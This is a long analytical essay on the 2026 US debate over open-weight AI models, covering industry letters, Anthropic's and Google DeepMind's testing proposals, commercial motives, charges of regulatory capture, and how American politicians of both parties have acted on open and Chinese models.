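The signatories base the safety claim mainly on the record of open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. The signatories also discuss cyberattacks but leave out biological weapons and sexual images, where defence is weakest. Three makers of image or video models, Black Forest Labs, Bria and Runway, are on the final list of signatories.

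The letter asks policymakers to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It does not specify when a restriction would stop being premature. It also does not commit signatories to publishing anything, so a company can sign it and keep its best model closed.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) expresses surprise at the letter's passage on distillation. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. They do not say whether a company acts unlawfully when it trains on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms of service. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on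 open-weight AI* points out that OpenAI signed the letter although it had accused DeepSeek of doing this.

Google and OpenAI joined the list of companies in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) over the first weekend. Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August, and the list had passed 270 a day later. It included Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic or Apple.

### Anthropic's reply

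In a response Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

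Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to that danger. His second fear is misuse and models that pursue the wrong goals, and here he thinks open weights may add risk, for the reasons given earlier. He proposes three measures:

- keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and act against smuggling;
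- act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but rejects its assumption that open weights necessarily help people build safeguards or help defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where he fears that attackers will have a strong advantage. Because the letter focuses mainly on dangers in software and Amodei on dangers in biology, both could be right about the dangers they discuss.

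Mandatory tests can still stop the release of particular open models. If the tests let developers offset dangerous capabilities with filters and monitoring, a closed model can pass where the same model with published weights would fail. Amodei accepts that open models may carry more risk, but wants tests to establish this case by case. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and mentions research on training methods that might make open weights safer. In June, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic therefore opposes a general ban on open models but supports a power to block individual ones.

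### Testing, access and pace

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, but would exempt all models below the frontier.

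The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft and the co-founder of Block praised Hassabis' plan for AI standards, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. All three companies also signed the letter on open weights. Support for testing is therefore a poor guide to who opposes openness, and much of the disagreement is about what should happen to an open model that fails the tests.

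Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. On 28 July he asked in the Wall Street Journal whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or everyone would have it, as the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) recounts. In a 6,500-word essay in August, he warned that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk. This is hard to reconcile with a 30-day review unless developers finish their other preparations during it. Meta's own board would approve its safety criteria for releases.

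A petition called "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories, who work for frontier AI companies, ask the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The petition does not mention open weights, but it bears on them indirectly, because an agreement among a few companies would be harder to enforce if many others could do automated research with a published model and enough chips.

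### Ball's case against a future dominated by open models

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to open weights mainly on the grounds that they deter investment in AI, an argument that appears in none of these documents. In a post on X on 17 July 2026, he also praised Kimi K3 and judged that models like it make the world slightly more dangerous, though not noticeably so yet.

Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, explains why. Once anyone can host a strong model, customers have a cheap alternative, so companies that sell closed models cannot charge as much and have less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also value them less and supply less capital. Ball thinks that if selling access no longer pays for training, the state probably will, providing AI as public infrastructure. He calls this "full AI communism" and a dystopia. As evidence, he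 recalls that while he worked in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

The letter's request for more computing for startups and researchers is a mild version of what those lobbyists wanted. Training costs are also a difficulty. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to buy the hardware and electricity to train a model. If open developers rely on distillation, they depend partly on training that closed companies have paid for.

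The step from there to state provision is weaker. Nvidia has a reason to pay for free models because they help it sell chips, and Meta can fund them from advertising. A licence like Kimi K3's can also bring in money from large hosts. Lambert accepts that open weights slow investment at the frontier but considers this good for society, since it gives people more time to solve hard problems and reduces the power of a few laboratories. He also doubts that the effect will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies. Readers who fear a race towards superintelligence could accept most of Ball's economic argument and see it as a reason to release weights.

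### How far business interest predicts positions

An alternative to the party-political explanation is that companies support whatever policy helps sell their products. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports a growing division along commercial lines, with infrastructure companies embracing open models and frontier laboratories more sceptical of them. The table compares what each actor sells with the position it took.

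| Actor | What it sells | Position its business suggests | Position in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | For wide release | Led the letter; founded an alliance for open security tools |
| Microsoft | Cloud hosting and software | For wide release | Signed on the first day; its chief executive praised Hassabis's plan |
| Replit | Services built on other companies' models | For wide release | Signed on the first day; opposed a ban on Chinese models |
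| Meta | Advertising | For release that undercuts rivals | Signed on the first day; published a smaller model |
| Moonshot AI | Paid access, with too few chips to meet demand | For release, with limits on hosts | Published Kimi K3 under a licence that restricts large hosts |
| Google | Advertising, cloud hosting and closed access | Mixed | Signed within days; Hassabis wants tests for open and closed frontier models |
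| OpenAI | Mainly closed access | Against strong open rivals | Signed within days; had warned about powerful open models |
| Anthropic | Closed access | Against strong open rivals | Did not sign; opposed a ban; wants mandatory tests |
| Mozilla, Linux Foundation, EleutherAI | Little or nothing that depends on selling models | No clear commercial interest | Signed |

Positions match commercial interests most closely among companies whose products are in greater demand when models are free. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, observes that Nvidia's largest AI customers are designing their own chips, so Nvidia may come to depend on thousands of smaller buyers. Replit's president told her that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Two days before the letter, 179 startups had written to the White House about keeping access to foreign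 models, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* describes their case as one of commercial survival.

A company's commercial interest depends on its resources and rank as well as its product. Moonshot publishes its weights even though it also sells access to its models. It ran short of computing capacity within days of K3's launch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets Moonshot reach users through other companies' hardware while it continues to sell its own service.

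OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well. They signed the letter although they still depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* emphasises. In the same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described OpenAI warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. The two companies may have signed because doing so had no downside for them, or because they feared government control over releases in general. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, may not want them to decide which models companies can offer. OpenAI also has its own open-weight models, so its support may be sincere.

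Business interest is a better predictor of what these companies do. Google and OpenAI publish some weights but keep their most capable models closed. Neither they nor Anthropic joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", a stronger position than the letter's. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, as Nvidia did, but their conduct is much closer to Anthropic's.

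The non-profit signatories support open weights without having a product to sell, though they have interests of their own. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that open tools give defenders more visibility and control, and the foundation's purpose is to promote open software. The 270 signatures represent fewer than 270 separate judgements, because some companies did not decide independently. Black Forest Labs and Mistral, both among the first 25 signatories, had already joined an Nvidia coalition to build open models on Nvidia's computers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reported. Apple's absence is hard to interpret, since it could profit from models that run on personal devices.

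Politics explains little of this pattern. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump fund, but on most practical points OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than to Palantir's or Nvidia's. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of an open internet, signed the same letter as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders backed Trump. These cases do not rule out that ideology influences individuals, because companies rarely publish positions that would cost them money and so seldom reveal what their leaders would otherwise choose.

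### Researchers

Academic researchers also have a professional interest in open models, which would probably persist whichever party held power. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says that academics cheer for open models because their research, including his own, depends on them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Stanford HAI, a university institute, argues that weights alone are not enough and that science needs fully open-source models.

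Most organisations of researchers who fear that AI could escape human control have stayed neutral on releasing weights, though they might be expected to oppose it, according to the writer Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Alexander is also neutral. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers time to warn of dangers and prepare. He also expects that a first serious incident of hacking or bioterrorism would prompt governments to act before the worst happened, so he thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political influence. He admits that the main weakness of this plan is that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a very large one becomes possible, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast.

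People can be right about claims that serve their own interests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) argues that open models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. This conclusion suits him as a co-founder of Anthropic, but he bases it on AISI's cybersecurity tests. On a simulated network where models had to complete a whole cyberattack, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it. Lambert warns that developers have reason to exaggerate their models' abilities and competitors to exaggerate the risks, so he wants evaluators independent of both.

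### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he thinks the company lobbies to hamstring Chinese competitors that threaten its business.

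The accusation has some merit, because a free model of similar quality reduces what Anthropic can charge, and each of Amodei's three measures would slow the companies that produce such models. The Hindustan Times notes that chip controls, testing and action on distillation all favour whoever already owns the computing power. Compulsory tests also cost a small developer a larger share of its income. Critics find Anthropic's complaint about distillation awkward because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

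Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal, and that he has held these positions for years. He opposes the ban that would help Anthropic most directly, and the tests he wants would cover his own models. He also welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and academics, which largely answers the complaint about small developers. The complaint about Kimi K3 remains, because that model would be capable enough to need testing and is the kind that competes with Anthropic.

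Anthropic asks for more government power over model releases even though that power has already hurt it. Export controls took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, though the company disputed the seriousness of the flaw that led to them. Refusing to sign the letter also did Anthropic more harm than signing would have, since it brought accusations of self-interest just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

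How a rule works matters more than why a company wants it. A company's motive does not show that a rule is bad, just as Nvidia's case for open weights is not wrong because open weights would increase its sales. Regulatory capture is a serious concern if the companies choose the tests, if the results stay secret, or if open models fail simply because they are open. Independent testers who publish their methods and measure marginal risk would make capture much harder. Hassabis's proposal meets this standard only in part, because it promises a board with independent experts but most of the money would come from the industry.

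### Positions that changed

Several companies have changed their policy on releasing weights without changing their leader. OpenAI has done so twice, and Meta has also reversed its policy. Meta published its Llama models, but Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would require the company to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder. In August 2026 Meta published the smaller Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, but it had not done so when RedMonk (2026) reviewed the market in early September.

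Concern about safety does not explain this sequence well. Models were more capable in 2026 than in 2025, so a company that closed its weights because it thought releasing them was dangerous had more reason to keep them closed. Zuckerberg may have become less worried about that danger, or more worried about centralisation. But Meta also had a commercial reason to release weights again. It was trying to undercut rivals whose prices he called extreme, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, while those rivals depend on fees. PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in his August essay and no mention of advertising.

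Chinese developers have become more open in some releases and more restrictive in others, though they all operate under the same government. RedMonk notes that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of its previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. Ball thinks Chinese companies publish weights partly from conviction and partly because few people would pay for a model that lags behind the leading ones. If the second reason matters more, they will publish less as they catch up.

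## What American politicians have done about open weights

Since 2022, American politicians in both parties have argued for and against open weights, and some of their sharpest disputes have been with members of their own party. They mainly debated whether anyone should publish powerful models until DeepSeek released R1 in 2025. Since then they have focused on Chinese models, and most of the restrictions they have proposed apply only to Chinese developers.

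### Letters, a report and a veto, 2022 to 2024

Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in the House, wrote to the White House about Stable Diffusion in September 2022. Law (2023), in *The coming AI 'culture war'*, quotes her calling such models "dual-use tools" that could lead to child sexual abuse images and disinformation. She asked officials to use any power they had, including export controls, against the release of similar models. Export controls normally govern what leaves the country, but a file on a public website is available abroad at once, so applying them to weights would come close to banning their publication.

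Law wrote that cultural battle lines were forming among AI researchers, some of whom wanted to offer models only through a paid connection while others took a more libertarian approach. In IEEE Spectrum in 2024, Stability AI's head of public policy also described a culture war between people who would restrict models by default and people who would not. Neither predicted that Democrats and Republicans would take opposite sides.

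In June 2023, after Meta's LLaMA leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Extracts from the letter in IEEE Spectrum show that they valued open software and data for science but thought developers could update and control centralised models more effectively when people abused them. The two senators disagree about most subjects, but they led the same subcommittee on privacy and technology, and both distrusted large technology companies.

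Two years after a Democratic congresswoman asked the White House to act against a release, the Biden administration decided against general restrictions on open weights. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report who could access their weights and how they protected them, but it did not require a licence to release a model. In the order, Biden also asked the Commerce Department to study open models. In July 2024 the department concluded that there was no need "right now" to restrict companies from making key components of powerful systems widely available, according to Fortune (2024). The NTIA, the Commerce agency that wrote the report, recommended that the government do its own research and build up expertise so that it could respond if the evidence changed.

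Democrats divided most openly over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take precautions against mass harm and to be able to shut the models down. Critics objected that nobody can shut down published weights. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, but many critics still feared that the bill would discourage open releases.

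The state Senate passed an early version of the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, so at most one Republican voted against it. Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, then opposed the bill, and eight House Democrats from California asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto it if it reached him. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September. Elon Musk, who was backing Trump for president, had supported the bill.

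Eshoo, one of the eight, had wanted federal action against Stable Diffusion, yet she opposed SB 1047, a state bill that would have regulated much larger models. Her party and the industry she represented had not changed. She may have treated the two cases differently because people were already making abusive images in 2022, while SB 1047 addressed catastrophes that had not happened.

### From open models to Chinese models

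DeepSeek's success gave American politicians new reasons both to support open weights and to fear them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chaired a House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, gave both kinds of reason (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). He worried that Americans would hand private data to a company under Chinese influence. He also said that much of the world's AI infrastructure rests on open-weight models, so the United States must not let China surpass it in them.

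Eight days later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, called DeepSeek a weapon for spying on Americans. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that the committee wanted wider and better-enforced export controls. The committee also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China. That accusation concerned the company's own service and is not an argument against the published weights, which people can run on a private server without sending DeepSeek anything.

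In July 2025 the Trump administration endorsed the release of open weights. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) leaves the choice between open and closed models to developers but calls on the government to create "a supportive environment for open models". It cites benefits for privacy and research, and argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

The change of administration therefore made little difference to whether the government restricted the release of weights, though the justification changed more. Biden's officials had found too little evidence of danger to justify restrictions, while Trump's also saw open models as a way to compete with China.

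Other Trump officials were meanwhile preparing measures against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a licence.
- It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, using its powers to protect supply chains.
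- The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Two security offices considered a public warning against using Chinese models.

The proposed order on hosting would have been stricter than it sounds, because few hosts could have honestly guaranteed that a large model was free of hidden flaws. Nobody can yet prove that. But the order would not have stopped people from downloading a model and running it themselves.

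Colleagues who wanted to keep regulation light blocked all four proposals. By July 2026 some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. The security hawks had become more vocal, and their case was stronger because of Kimi K3.

### The order of 2 June and the review that left out open models

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked for a voluntary system in which companies would submit advanced models to the government before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he had cancelled a stricter version just over a week earlier because he thought it might hurt American competitiveness.

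David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, helped secure the shorter, 30-day review period and kept participation voluntary. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for language to prevent compulsory licensing. The final order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This protects developers of open-weight models as well as closed laboratories.

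Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It also specifies that it does not restrict open models after their release. During a review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it.

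A developer could meet all those conditions before publishing weights, and because publication can't be undone, there is a reason to test open models first. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review should include them, and notes that the exemption appears to cover American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones.

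The exemption makes practical sense for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, says the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3, because it relies on companies wanting good relations with the American government. Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. That would fit with Sacks's influence, but Stanley reports that White House officials said they wanted both open and closed models to succeed.

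Officials have also left open the possibility of adding open models to the framework later, according to people who knew about the August meeting (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). In October, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, warned that open-source models could serve good or "nefarious" purposes (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*), but he did not propose restricting them.

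On 6 October, Democrats were pressing the White House about the AI framework, which was still secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week earlier, leading AI executives had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

### Sacks and the China hawks

Republicans disagree about whether closed American companies or Chinese open models are the greater danger. Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed person close to the administration told Axios that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. Dario Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated one.

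Sacks defends closed models as well as open ones. In June, after the administration limited access to the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models, he warned that it was abandoning its strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. His positions on open and closed models are consistent if he opposes most restrictions on AI and sees open weights as protection against monopoly.

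The hawks want more government action. In April 2026 Bill Huizenga, a House Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, with Moolenaar as a co-sponsor. The bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract capabilities from American models, and to consider sanctions against them, according to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. It targets distillation rather than publishing weights, but sanctions could still make it harder for Americans to use those organisations' open models.

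The House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to take up the bill that month. PBS noted that the bill's prospects were hard to judge and quoted Chan as saying that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July, but the administration had imposed none by the time Reuters reviewed the subject in November.

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, made the fullest case for action on 20 November. They published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models, with the House Select Committee on China's press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Under these, the government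 would ban Chinese models from its own systems and from work under federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

These recommendations would extend an existing ban. A Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, excluded DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies, as Mint reports in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

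In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is weaker for models that companies run themselves, because a downloaded copy can run without a connection to its maker. The chairmen's argument that Chinese models are harder to trace is stronger, because a company can modify and rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

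In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the chairmen's account of specific dangers vague. They warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system. He is more impressed by their proposal for a national open-weight initiative, which would give developers public computing power, shared testing, and customers through federal purchasing.

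The initiative would also give American developers lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren jokes that this will horrify lobbyists at OpenAI and Anthropic, since it could allow a legal form of distillation. The chairmen distinguish permitted use from theft, so they can consistently support this while punishing Chinese developers for unauthorised extraction. They are also much more willing than Sacks's allies to use the state, and Dean Ball's objection to subsidised open models would apply directly to their plan.

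Neither the bans nor the initiative takes effect unless Congress or an agency adopts it. Garbarino and Moolenaar had already combined the two aims in the July letter they sent during the investigation. In a statement from the House Homeland Security Committee, they said that federal policy should both scrutinise reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American open-weight alternatives.

In November Reuters reported that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' version of the story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing through new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or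 would become a formal rule. The government might have had to disclose its own use, since Reuters had found in September that a federal website relied on a model from Alibaba.

### Bills in Congress

The bill most directly about open weights comes from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. His Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department identify what prevents people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. A House subcommittee approved it on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The full Energy and Commerce Committee, which was due to consider it next, does not appear to have acted on it by early December.

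Evans's bill would also require public assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering privacy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and threats involving biological and other weapons. The department would compare them with American models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. This is a reasonable way to study competition but a poor way to study misuse, because if an American and a Chinese model give the same help with a biological weapon, a criminal can download either.

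At the hearing on the bill, Evans said that China was dominating the open-source race through theft and subsidy. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* records a different explanation from a witness, who said Chinese companies had turned to open models partly because they could not match America's closed ones. If so, releasing open models may appeal less to American companies that can sell access to a leading model.

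A bipartisan draft bill would regulate the largest developers whether or not they publish weights. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. Its safety provisions would require developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would also have to publish risk assessments before each release. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model's role in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

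A revenue threshold spares small developers, but it is a poor measure of the danger from open weights. A large company such as Meta would have duties that a startup publishing an equally capable model might not, even though the startup's lower revenue would not restrict who could download its model.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a system of audits and transparency reports. Critics soon revived the argument over SB 1047. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi reports an early analysis that found the FRONTIER Act would not end open source but objected that regulators could move the thresholds. He replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government learns about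 it.

That reply is sound about future models, since some could be too dangerous to publish, but it does not settle how much discretion regulators should have. A law could address much of the critics' fear by requiring a finding of high marginal risk before regulators could restrict a release.

By mid-September the FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November. He also hoped to combine the bill with related ones for a possible vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, urged Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation. The most controversial part of the package, which would override state laws on how developers build models, has little to do with publishing weights but could decide many votes.

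### Democrats in 2026

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August about its limits on access to closed models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. They argued that the administration's unpredictable approach gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The senators wanted public rules set by law.

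Like the Republican chairmen, the senators fear reliance on Chinese models. The chairmen attribute this reliance mainly to price and performance, while the senators emphasise uncertainty about American models. The senators do not ask for restrictions on American open weights in their letter, so it cannot count as opposition to release.

Hillary Clinton's warning in September was more hostile to open models, at least as her critics describe it. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says she considers them riskier than equally powerful closed ones. In *Hillary Clinton Explains AI Dangers, and I Am Persuaded Now*, a sarcastic column on a conservative website, Strom (2026) accuses her and the investor Reid Hoffman of helping Anthropic and OpenAI build an oligopoly.

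Both accounts come from opponents and may simplify her position. Clinton holds no office, but her fame could still matter, because a well-known Democrat criticising open models gives conservative writers a partisan reason to defend them.

Both parties are also divided internally over AI regulation in general. On 14 September Trump called talk of an AI takeover a "hoax", while the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to speed up two AI safety bills. These disputes are a poor guide to positions on open weights, since Trump rejects most new restrictions on American AI but his administration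 has banned a Chinese open model from government systems.

### Counting the cases

The table lists the main actions and their status as known in early December 2026. "For release" includes letting developers decide whether to publish, and "against release" includes statements that open models are more dangerous. An action against Chinese developers does not count as opposition to release in general.

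| Action | Who acted | Party | Direction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Eshoo | Democratic | Against release | A request only |
| Letter to Meta, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Both | Against release | A request only |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Biden administration | Democratic | For release, with monitoring | Advice from a past administration |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Wiener for, Newsom against | Democrats on both sides | Limits on the largest models, open or closed | Vetoed |
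| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Trump administration | Republican | For release | Published policy |
| Drafts on Chinese models, 2025 | Trump officials for and against | Republican administration divided | Against Chinese models only | Halted |
| Model theft bill, April 2026 | Huizenga and Moolenaar | Republican | Against Chinese and Russian distillation only | Before a House committee in April |
| Order and review framework, June–August 2026 | Trump administration | Republican | For release | Voluntary; text still secret in October |
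| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Both | Neither; covers large developers | Awaiting a hearing in September |
| Letter on access, August 2026 | Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly | Democratic | Neither; fears reliance on Chinese models | A request only |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, September 2026 | Evans | Republican | For American models, against Chinese ones | Through subcommittee |
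| Warning, September 2026 | Clinton | Democratic | Against release | A statement only |
| DeepSeek exclusion, October 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Republican administration | Against one Chinese developer | Ordered |
| Disclosure plan, November 2026 | Treasury and White House officials | Republican administration | Against Chinese models only | Under discussion in November |
| House report, November 2026 | Garbarino and Moolenaar | Republican | For American models, against Chinese ones | Recommendations only |

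Democrats and Republicans acted together in two of the fifteen cases, the letter to Meta and the FRONTIER Act. In two more, SB 1047 and the 2025 drafts, people on the same side of national politics opposed each other. Party cannot explain the positions in these four cases. Administrations of different parties also separately chose not to restrict release, in the NTIA report and the Action Plan.

The cases show a partisan pattern if those aimed only at foreign developers are excluded, along with the senators' letter, which took no side on release. That leaves seven actions, each taken by a single party. Democrats opposed release in two of their three, and Republicans supported it, at least for American models, in all four of theirs.

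Seven cases are too few to establish much. If party made no difference and the cases were independent, the chance that both actions against release would fall among the three Democratic ones is

(3/7) × (2/6) = 1/7, or about 14%.

The cases are not independent either. The Action Plan and the June order came from the same White House, and Sacks influenced both. All four Republican actions also came after DeepSeek's breakthrough, while two of the three Democratic ones came before it. A Republican senator signed the letter to Meta in 2023, when Chinese competition in open models was a much smaller concern.

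A model's country of origin predicts politicians' positions better than their party does. Six of the eleven actions since the start of 2025 at least partly target foreign developers, and the five Democratic senators also worried about Chinese models. None of the eleven would specifically forbid an American company from publishing weights, although Clinton's reported view could support such a rule.

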